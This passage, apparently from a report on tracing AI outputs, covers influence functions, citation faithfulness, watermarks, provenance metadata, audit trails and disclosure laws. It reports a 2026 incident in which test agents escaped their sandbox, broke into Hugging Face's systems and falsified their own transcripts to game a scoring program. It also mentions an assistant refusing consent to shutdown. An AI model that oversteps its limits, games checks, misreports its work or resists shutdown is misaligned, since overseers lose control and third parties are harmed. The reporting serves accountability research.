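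I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training document and θ is the model's weights. L(z, θ) is the loss on z, which measures how badly the model predicts the document's text, and f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how the slope of that loss changes as the weights change. With N documents in the training data, I(z)/N estimates how much f would change if a second copy of z were added, and −I(z)/N estimates the change if z were removed.

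The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of L, with the minus sign, is the direction in which z pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the weights, because the rest of the data resists changes more strongly in some directions than in others. The gradient of f converts the change in the weights into a change in the output.

For example, a model might have a single weight and predict that weight for every input. If its training data are 2, 4 and 9 and its loss is half the squared error, the best weight is the average, 5. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the formula predicts that adding a second 9 would raise the weight by 4/3, or about 1.33. The average would actually rise by 1, to 6. The formula overestimates the change because it treats the effect as linear, but with thousands of examples the error would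 be negligible.

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries, so it is too large to store, let alone invert. It may not have an inverse, because many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the formula's assumptions do not hold.

Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced the Hessian with a related matrix and added a small constant to its diagonal to guarantee that it had an inverse. They approximated this matrix with a method called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. For a layer that converts 4,000 numbers into 4,000 others, the full matrix would have 256 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have about 32 million in total. This let the researchers study models with up to 52 billion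 weights, compared with at most 300 million in earlier work.

One of their test cases was an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with the reply but had little to do with its subject. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage came from a story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. These passages had few words in common with the reply, so a verbatim search would have missed them. However, the assistant was a fine-tuned model, and the researchers calculated the influences for the version before fine-tuning.

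A passage can also match a chatbot's output without having influenced it. Suppose the insurer's chatbot copies "Your policy covers water damage" from the brochure in its prompt, and a forum post in the training data contains the same sentence. A search of the training data would find the post, but the chatbot would have written the sentence without it.

### Testing the estimates

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks are often a poor match for the effect of real retraining. They also searched only part of the training data and left out the attention layers. More recent studies have tested such estimates against retrained models or known sources.

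*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports the most accurate results. Ilyas and Engstrom go back through every step of the training run to calculate exactly how each example's weight affected the final output, rather than approximating the Hessian. They also fix all random choices, such as data order, so that their predictions apply to one particular model. To test the method, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B repeatedly, each time leaving out a random 1 percent of the examples. The predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

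Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that the method needs a separate pass back through the training run for every output. Each pass takes about as much computation as the training itself. That may be acceptable for a small fine-tuning run, but hardly anyone could afford the computing power to trace one answer through the full training of a commercial model. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by measuring combinations of outputs and estimating the individual influences from them. The language model in their tests had only 92 million weights.

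Approximations that need less computation are less reliable. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact. For outputs that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the sentences highly. When the pattern was the use of words like "few" after "there are", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, the best result was 35 percent, and only 26 percent for models trained on Wikipedia.

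Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris without France, and only 19 percent mentioned both. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by just 3 to 4 percentage points. Either the models learned many facts indirectly or the filter missed some of the statements. In both cases, there may be no single document that taught a model a given fact.

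Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this uncertainty by teaching invented facts to a model with 4 billion weights, so they knew every source. When each fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the sources. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, it found less than 10 percent. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent. Keyword search with BM25 did well throughout, partly because the invented names were unique and so easy to find.

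The researchers traced much of the problem to the usual loss. The gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. If the model has learned a fact well and p is 0.99, this factor shrinks the gradient for the word that states the fact to a hundredth. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Removing the factor also improved results on another benchmark, but the full gain was measured on invented facts in a fine-tuned model, where tracing is unusually easy.

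Developers can already use influence functions to find documents worth examining, but these functions are not a sound basis for deciding whose work produced an answer or who should be paid for it. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken estimates could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

### Citations

Many chatbots and AI search engines look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The software divides a collection of documents into short passages and searches for those most relevant to the question. It then puts these passages in the prompt, usually numbered, and instructs the model to cite them. A reader can follow a citation without access to the model's weights or training data.

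A cited source may not support the sentence it is attached to. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four AI search engines and found that about a quarter of citations did not support their sentences. Only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations. These products have since changed or closed, so the figures may not reflect current rates.

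A source can also support a sentence without having contributed to it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and also helped to cause it. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany may answer from memory and then cite any passage that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization. Some systems write the complete answer before searching for sources, so their citations cannot be faithful.

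Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by asking Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents, to answer questions with citations. They then copied a few words from an answer into another document and asked again. If the model repeated the statement but now cited the altered document, it had probably chosen the citation by matching words. This happened in 12 percent of cases when the altered document was random, and in 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited.

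*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

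On three sets of questions with passages from Wikipedia, the model moved its citation to the altered passage in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases. On a set with web passages, the rate was 2.9 percent. For comparison, the researchers also ran the test without planting any words. This control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. The looser count accepts a citation anywhere in the answer, and by that count the model cited these passages every time even without planted words. A high raw rate for these passages would therefore not show that the planted words had any effect.

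The two studies used different models and planted different words, and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the original statement, so the difference between 57 and 14 percent does not show that newer models cite more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. These did not cite more faithfully, although the study could have missed differences of less than about 7 percentage points.

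Both rates measure how easily planted words can attract a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model may well have used the Ledger article the first time. A more informative test, as with the insurer's old and current brochures, is to change the relevant fact in the cited document and see whether the answer changes.

### Watermarks

To link a text to the system that wrote it, the developer can build a statistical signal into the choice of tokens. One common design works as follows:

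1. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part.
2. It slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, then applies softmax and picks a token as usual.
3. To check a text, someone with the key works out the same divisions and counts the green tokens.

Readers don't notice anything, because the green part changes with every token. The detector compares the count with what chance would produce:

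z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose γ is one half and a text of 200 tokens has 130 green ones instead of the expected 100. Then z is about 4.2, and fewer than 1 in 50,000 unwatermarked texts of that length would have at least that many green tokens. A text of 20 tokens with the same share would have 13 green ones, and about 13 percent of unwatermarked texts of that length would have at least that many. A watermark is therefore of little use for a single sentence such as the one about flood cover.

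Predictable text also weakens the signal. If the next word is almost certainly "damage", a small bonus for green tokens will not change the choice. Essays and stories leave more room for a watermark than short factual answers or standard computer code.

Rewriting removes the signal gradually. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens and the new ones are green only by chance, the expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to 115, and z falls to about 2.1. Roughly one unmarked text in 50 would score at least that high, so a university that used this score as its threshold would wrongly flag about 200 of 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves. Translating the text or having another model paraphrase it can remove the signal almost completely.

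Google uses a watermark called SynthID for text and images from its Gemini models. In images, the signal is in the pixels and can survive moderate compression or cropping, but not every alteration. A detector for one company's watermark cannot recognise another's, and someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. A negative result therefore does not show that a person wrote a text, but a positive result on a long text is good evidence that a particular system produced much of it.

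Even a positive watermark test doesn't show who gave the system its instructions. It may also mislead if someone changed the text afterwards. Inserting "not" into a watermarked paragraph can reverse its meaning while leaving in place nearly all the green tokens that the detector counts.

### Signed metadata

A file can also carry a record of its origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a standard for these records, which are known to the public as Content Credentials. The software that creates a picture records which tool made it, and programs that later edit the picture can add their changes. The record includes a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The software signs the record with a private cryptographic key.

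Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recalculate the hash. If someone has changed even one pixel without updating the record, the new hash will not match the recorded one. Unlike watermark detection, this check does not depend on a statistical threshold, and it can show that a machine made the picture and identify the company and the tool. OpenAI attaches such records to pictures from ChatGPT, so the law firm's cover picture in the earlier example probably had one at first.

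However, the record is easy to lose. A screenshot does not copy it, and many websites remove metadata when users upload a file. Text copied from a chat window has no file to hold a record. A valid signature proves only who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, so a signed record can still contain a false statement about the picture's origin.

Developers can combine watermarks with signed metadata by using a watermark that points to a stored copy of the signed record. If a website strips the metadata, a detector may still find the record through the watermark.

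### What disclosure laws let outsiders trace

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027. In the European Commission's template for the summary, providers name large public datasets and the web domains from which they collected the most content, generally the top 10 percent. They do not have to list individual pages or works.

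California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. In it, developers must identify the datasets' sources or owners and disclose, among other things, whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information and whether they were bought or licensed.

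Neither law lets an outsider trace an output to a document. A newspaper may learn from an EU summary that a developer collected text from its website, but not which articles the developer used or whether they influenced a particular answer. To run a search like OLMoTrace's, the newspaper would need the full training data, which most developers do not publish. If the summary doesn't list the newspaper's domain, the newspaper can't conclude that the developer left its articles out, since the site may fall below the threshold or the developer may have collected copies from other websites.

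Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that the content is artificial. The Digital Omnibus gives systems that were already on the market a few more months to comply. The marks must be as robust and reliable as is technically feasible. The requirement has exceptions, such as for tools that only assist with standard editing.

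This duty could help a newspaper check whether a picture is artificial, but the mark does not have to identify the user or the prompt, and it may not survive editing. The duty would do little for the insurer's customer. The single sentence she has is too short for a reliable watermark test, and even a perfect mark would not show that the software had given the model an old brochure.

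## Records of how a system was built and what it did

Only the insurer's records can show that its software gave the chatbot an old brochure. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Joshua Kroll says such records should establish how a system worked, how people created it, and for what purpose. The insurer would need the prompt containing the brochure, the name of whoever chose the documents, and a statement of what the chatbot was for. If the insurer meant the chatbot only to direct customers to the right form, any answer about flood cover, even a correct one, was a fault. Kroll derived his requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, and found gaps between those requirements and the tools practitioners have.

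Records document events that happened once, such as a person approving a brochure. If nobody wrote down who approved it, no experiment on the model will recover the name. Explaining an output is a different task, which a researcher who still has the model can try years later.

Records also have to cover more than the model. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) proposes recording the inputs that led to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects. For the insurer, these records might cover the brochure, the chatbot's answer and the customer's subsequent choice not to buy separate flood insurance. Singh and colleagues point out that holding someone accountable may not require looking inside the model. Often the hard part is finding out which organisations took part and what data passed between them.

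### What goes into an audit trail

A more detailed design comes from Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. Companies that build on language models already keep many records. Training software saves settings and test scores, and version control saves every change to the code. But approvals are often in emails, and a published model description covers only the state of the model on its release date. The researchers want all of this in one time-ordered sequence, with entries from each stage of a system's life:

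- Pretraining: the sources and licences of the data, the filtering, the training settings and the decision to release the model.
- Choice of a base model: its exact version, how the company obtained it, the conditions of use and the person responsible.
- Adaptation: the data for any further training, the prompts and document collections, and the test results with their scope.
- Deployment: which version went live, where and for whom, with which settings, and who may change it.
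- Operation: usage, alarms, complaints and repairs.

Software writes most of these entries, but people write the approvals, risk waivers and attestations. An approval authorises a step, a risk waiver permits an exception to the rules under stated conditions, and an attestation is a formal statement, for example that a licence covers the training data. Each entry written by a person records who is responsible, the reasons and the scope. All entries use the same identifiers for models, datasets and deployments, so an auditor can extract every entry about one version of a product.

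The storage is append-only, so the software can add entries but not edit or delete them. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library to show that a company can add such a trail to its existing tools with little effort. They leave it to future research to study how auditors would use the trails and whether keeping them changes anyone's behaviour.

### What a hash chain proves

An administrator with full access to a computer can usually edit a file that other users cannot. To make such edits detectable, the library links the entries in a hash chain:

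hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ is the hash stored with it, and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry. H is a hash function, as in signed metadata. The library uses SHA-256, which produces 64-character hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so the library uses the word "GENESIS" in place of the previous hash.

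A toy version shows the effect. Let H(h, e) be the remainder after dividing 7h + e by 101, and start with h₀ = 1. The entries 20, 35 and 50 then give the hashes 27, 22 and 2. If someone later changes the first entry to 21, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets 28, 29 and 51. None of these match the stored hashes, so the auditor knows that someone has altered the log and that the trouble starts at the first entry. (It is easy to find another entry with the same result for this toy function, which is why real systems use SHA-256.)

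Someone who controls the whole file can get around this by recalculating every hash after the altered entry, which takes a computer seconds. Deleting entries from the end of the log is even simpler, because the remaining ones still form an unbroken chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain would reveal both alteration and truncation, but this holds only if someone outside the company's control has kept a copy of the latest hash. Their design does let a company deposit hashes with an external timestamping service. A regulator that received only the latest hash each evening could later detect any change to the entries logged by then.

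With such outside copies, a hash chain proves that the entries have kept their content and order since the company wrote them, but not that they were true. If an employee writes an approval on Friday and dates it Tuesday, the chain preserves the false date. A regulator that holds Wednesday's hash can at least show that the entry was written after Wednesday. The chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the numbering.

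### The log of a mortgage assistant

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an imaginary bank whose assistant, BankGPT, answers customers' questions about mortgages, while human loan officers make the lending decisions. The bank rents a base model from a provider and trains it further on its own customer service transcripts and mortgage policies. Months after the launch, a loan officer passes on a complaint. A customer followed the assistant's advice, but underwriters told her that the mortgage it recommended did not suit her income and risk profile.

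Suppose that the customer is self-employed, that she used the assistant on 19 May, and that the log contains these entries. (The details are invented, but the event types come from the proposal.)

| No. | Time | Event | Actor | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Feb, 10:12 | Approval | Model risk committee | Base model and transcript dataset 3, for answering mortgage questions |
| 2 | 2 Mar, 16:40 | Evaluation | Test software | Assistant 1.2 with prompt template 7: 470 of 500 answers correct; no questions about irregular incomes |
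| 3 | 4 Mar, 09:05 | Risk waiver | Head of digital channels | Launch without a test on irregular incomes, for at most 10% of app users, until 30 April |
| 4 | 5 Mar, 08:00 | Deployment completed | Deployment software | Assistant 1.2, template 7, temperature 0.3, 10% of app users |
| 5 | 6 May, 18:22 | Serving configuration changed | Engineer 41 | Template 8 replaces template 7; all app users |
| 6 | 19 May, 14:31 | Response metadata | Serving software | Assistant 1.2, template 8; hashes of question and answer |

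The bank can establish much of what happened from these records without interviewing anyone. Version 1.2 of the assistant answered the customer, using template 8 and a temperature of 0.3. The bank had never tested the assistant on incomes like hers, and the head of digital channels knew this. The waiver that allowed the launch anyway had expired 19 days before the conversation. Engineer 41 extended the assistant to all users, and the log contains no approval for this.

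The log does not show whether Engineer 41 had permission by telephone, whether the 470 answers were correct, or why the committee was satisfied with its dataset. It also does not show what the customer asked, because it contains only hashes of the question and the answer. If she has saved the conversation, the bank can hash her copy and compare the result with the log, but a single extra space would produce a different hash.

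The log also cannot show that template 8 caused the bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not that one caused another. The bank can still use the log to decide which experiment to run. If the assistant recommends the unsuitable mortgage in 61 of 100 runs with template 8 and in 4 of 100 with template 7, the change of template very probably caused the bad advice. To run that experiment, the bank needs the text of the question, the product catalogue as it stood on 19 May, and the same model.

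### Why an answer may not replay

Even with all of these, the bank may not get the original answer again. Saved random numbers would let it repeat the random choice of tokens, but rounding is harder to control. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

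Real chips keep more digits, but the order of additions still affects the last ones. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change that order. The difference hardly ever matters, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can determine which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. If this happened at 1 token in 1,000, repeating a request would produce an identical 500-token answer only about 61 percent of the time, even at a temperature of zero.

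A company that wants to know what its system wrote has to save the text. Rerunning the question helps estimate how often the system gives a certain kind of answer, but it cannot prove that a particular customer received that answer.

The model may also have changed or disappeared. The bank's log names "assistant 1.2", but the provider runs the model on its own servers and could alter it without changing the name. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) distinguishes such labels from content-addressed identifiers, which are hashes computed from the content itself and therefore change when it does. In one case the paper describes, a product's release label had been wrong for twelve releases in a row, although every hash in the same record was correct.

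The assistant's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools, documents and settings as well as its model, so a hash of the model alone would not be enough. Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or run models, and found none that records a hash of this whole combination by default. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 give each combination a fixed version number, but operators refer to it by a name that they can redirect to another version. One independent researcher did the survey and graded every item twice. Some platforms may record more than their documentation mentions.

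Outside checks are weaker still. *Silent Updates*, a study Azarang cites, examined nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host models for others. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one in the documentation. The bank can hash its own prompt template, but it has to rely on the provider's statement about which model is running.

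### Several companies and private data

The bank's assistant depends on at least one other company, and many systems depend on more. Singh and colleagues observe that an organisation usually can't follow data once it passes to another organisation or even another piece of software. If the provider trained the base model on faulty mortgage guidance, the bank's log would have no record of it.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies exchange signed references instead of their full logs. A model provider would publish the number of an entry in its log, with a hash of the model and a few harmless facts, and sign them with a cryptographic key. A bank using the model could then include this reference in its own log. An auditor could confirm that the two logs refer to the same model without seeing the provider's training data. The auditor would know only that the provider has a record, and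 would still need access to it to find out what it contains.

Public code leaves similar gaps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how the social network X selects posts, using the roughly 615,000 lines of code the company has voluntarily released. They started from the list of posts a user sees and followed each decision back to the component behind it. At 13 points they could trace no further in the published code because the working system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that decide which posts to remove and how to rank the rest were among the hardest to inspect, and X's use of its language model Grok has made this worse.

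The release also contained old code that the current system no longer uses. If Bekavac and Mayer had not checked for this, they would have mistaken 36 references to settings in that code for further gaps. They add that outsiders cannot confirm that the code a company discloses is the code it runs, which is the same problem the bank has with its provider.

Privacy limits what a company should record. Customers tell a mortgage assistant about their debts, illnesses and divorces. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging descriptive data instead of full text where possible, and hiding or summarising personal details. They also warn that companies could use the logs to monitor workers and users. Hashing protects personal details only partly, because anyone who suspects an entry hides the figure "£30,000" can hash that figure and check whether the two hashes match.

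Append-only storage also seems to conflict with a customer's right to have her data erased. A company can reconcile the two by storing conversations separately and keeping only their hashes in the chain, which remains valid when the company deletes a conversation. But nobody can then investigate what the assistant told the customer, so the company has to decide how long complaints may reasonably take to arrive.

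### A link without a justification

The bank's log links the assistant of 19 May to a test, a waiver and a deployment. A reader could easily conclude from this that the bank followed a proper procedure. Azarang calls the missing property justifiability, which asks whether the evidence at the time supported putting the system into service. Provenance and traceability only describe what happened, whereas a check for justifiability can refuse the step. The paper sets four conditions for it, and the change of 6 May fails three:

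- Artifact continuity: the software that the company tested is the software that it deployed. The bank used version 1.2 throughout, so it meets this condition, as far as the label can be trusted.
- Behavioural continuity: the instructions, tools, documents and settings are also those of the test. The bank tested template 7 and then ran template 8.
- Evidence continuity: the evidence concerns this combination and not an earlier one. The bank's only test is from 2 March.
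- Authority continuity: the permission covers what actually went into service, at the right time. The waiver covered 10 percent of app users until 30 April.

A program could have compared these entries on 6 May and blocked the change, months before the complaint. But the rule has to cover the right events. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires approval before every deployment. That rule would not have stopped engineer 41, because the log lists the new template as a configuration change rather than a deployment.

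Automatic checks of this kind depend on companies filling in the records. Azarang describes a system for releasing AI software that had an evaluation suite and a check that could block a release. The field that should have identified the tested system was empty in all fourteen of its evidence records, and the fault was found only by an outside tool. A program can also verify only that an authorised committee approved the dataset after the evidence existed, not whether the committee thought carefully first.

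### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off and in an environment meant to have no internet access. The incident is an unusually good test of what records can establish, because both companies and an outside organisation have published what they found in the records.

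OpenAI's technical report gives most of these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut that service down |
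| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent whose owner it does not know |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert, which nobody yet connects with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection |
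| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were involved |

It took nine days from the start of the break-in, and four from the public announcement, to establish whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already stated that an autonomous AI system drove the intrusion from beginning to end. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes this account as the victim's view. Hugging Face could see from its logs what the agents did, but not who had started them.

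The answer came from comparing two companies' records. OpenAI's responders found passwords and keys for Hugging Face among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. It also found the same storage account and the address of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. Signed references between the companies would not have helped, because neither knew that its records concerned the other.

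The earlier delay had a different cause. OpenAI had recorded warning signs for weeks, but it reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also claims that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but recognising a new kind of incident is harder than catching a known one in hindsight.

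### What the logs established and what remained inference

The records were detailed enough to reconstruct much of what the agents did. According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. It recovered them from logs in an outside computing environment the agents had used, and compared them with its own platform's logs. OpenAI could tell which of its models had carried out which steps. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a smaller part.

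METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in 2026. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, with access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

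Some of the first conclusions from the logs were wrong. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later corrected the reported duration of the campaign and the role of a third party. The organisation that maintains ExploitGym had not taken part in OpenAI's test. An unknown person had set up the outside environment and named it CyberGym, but the name did not establish who owned it.

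The agents' motive is even less certain. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, because many already believed their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to make the program accept a false success. METR published more evidence for its interpretation, including quotes from the agents' messages and chains of thought. But a chain of thought can leave out what influenced a model, and the researchers could read only a small share of the material themselves. They left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

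METR also had to reconstruct the times of many events, and a small part of the agents' activity is missing from the data. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. OpenAI set the investigation's period and questions in agreement with METR, excluding the effectiveness of its safeguards and its response. METR's report therefore cannot settle whether someone at OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June.

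The most serious problem is that some agents falsified their own transcripts. They expected the scoring program to read the transcripts and found a way to make them show a different command or result from the real one. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of this kind, but it cannot rule out having missed subtler ones.

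OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This appears to conflict with METR's statement. They could both be true if METR's transcripts differed from those logs, but METR believed that it had the real transcripts. METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own, so it did not address the difference.

A hash chain would not have prevented these falsifications, because the results were already false when the software recorded them. A second record that the agents do not control gives better protection. Hugging Face's platform logs were such a record for actions that reached its systems, since an agent that altered its transcript at OpenAI did not also alter those logs. For the same protection inside OpenAI, monitoring would have to run outside the agents' environment.

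An audit trail that protected privacy by storing hashes and summaries instead of text would have shown when the agents in this incident were active, but METR could not have used it to investigate why they joined the attack. OpenAI could keep everything because this was an internal test with no customer conversations. A bank cannot do the same with its customers.

### The logging duty in the AI Act

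Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and events that the provider and the deployer need in order to monitor it in use. Systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

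Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is short for a mortgage, which may run for 25 years. However, banks must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires, which can mean keeping them longer. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment.

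Ojewale and colleagues describe Article 12 as a way for regulators to verify that a system operated as intended. A log that complies with the article may not be enough for this. The article does not require a hash chain or any other protection against later changes, and it covers the operation of the system, not the approvals behind it. Other articles require technical documentation and a quality management system, which should cover some of the human decisions, but Article 12 does not require a company to combine these records with the log in one sequence.

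The bank's assistant, BankGPT, would be a borderline case because it describes the bank's products but also estimates what customers can afford. The Act's high-risk list includes programs that assess customers' creditworthiness, but not those that only describe products. OpenAI's test would probably fall outside the duty, because the Act largely exempts testing that a developer does before putting a model on the market. The insurer's chatbot is not on the high-risk list. Unless another law requires the insurer to keep such records, its customer has to rely on the insurer having chosen to log which brochure the software supplied.

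## Accountability and the claim that no one can explain the model

Suppose the insurer did log everything. The log shows that its software supplied the chatbot with an outdated brochure. The customer's house has since flooded, and she asks the insurer to honour what the chatbot told her. The insurer replies that it cannot answer for the sentence because nobody can explain why the model wrote it. Set out in full, the excuse is a short argument:

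1. No one can say how the model reached its output.
2. People can answer for an outcome only if they can explain the mechanism that produced it.
3. So no one can answer for this output.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the customer has to show that at least one of them is false.

She can partly answer the claim that nobody knows how the model reached its output. Nobody can give her a readable account of the whole computation, and researchers still disagree about how much of a large model they can read. But she wants to know why her insurer told her something false, and the insurer can find out a good deal about that. It can run her question through the model with the old brochure and with the current one, and look up who approved the brochure.

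Even if the insurer could find out none of this, its excuse would still depend on the premise that people are accountable only for what they can explain mechanically, which is much weaker than its other premise.

### Conduct and mechanism

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify itself to a forum that can question it, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. The forum can be a court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee. Bovens was thinking of new public authorities in the European Union, but the definition fits companies just as well.

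To apply it, Cooper and colleagues ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. In the flood case, the insurer has to answer to its customer, and to a court if she sues, for giving her false information about her policy. It has to explain its own conduct, which it can do without describing the model's neurons. It needs to say why it let a chatbot answer questions about cover, why it left an old brochure in the document collection, and whether it tested the system on such questions.

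The excuse that no one can explain the model shifts attention from what was done to the internal mechanism that produced it. By that reasoning, no employer could be held responsible for a clerk's mistake, since nobody can trace the events in the clerk's brain that led to it.

A more careful defender of the insurer would offer a version of the premise that is harder to dismiss: people can fairly answer only for what they could have foreseen or prevented, and they could do neither without understanding the mechanism.

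### Kroll's argument

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, calls the idea of a purely opaque system a category error. People who say nobody can understand a system are looking at the tool when they should look at the people who designed, built and deployed it. Somebody decided what the system was for and judged it good enough for that purpose, and others can examine the reasons for those decisions even if the system's arithmetic remains obscure.

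Kroll distinguishes two ways of understanding a system without following its mechanism step by step. Intensional understanding concerns the system's design, including what its makers wanted it to do, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Extensional understanding comes from measuring inputs, outputs and consequences. His example is ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a program that rates how likely arrested people are to offend again. By examining the program's results rather than its formula, the journalists found that it wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people.

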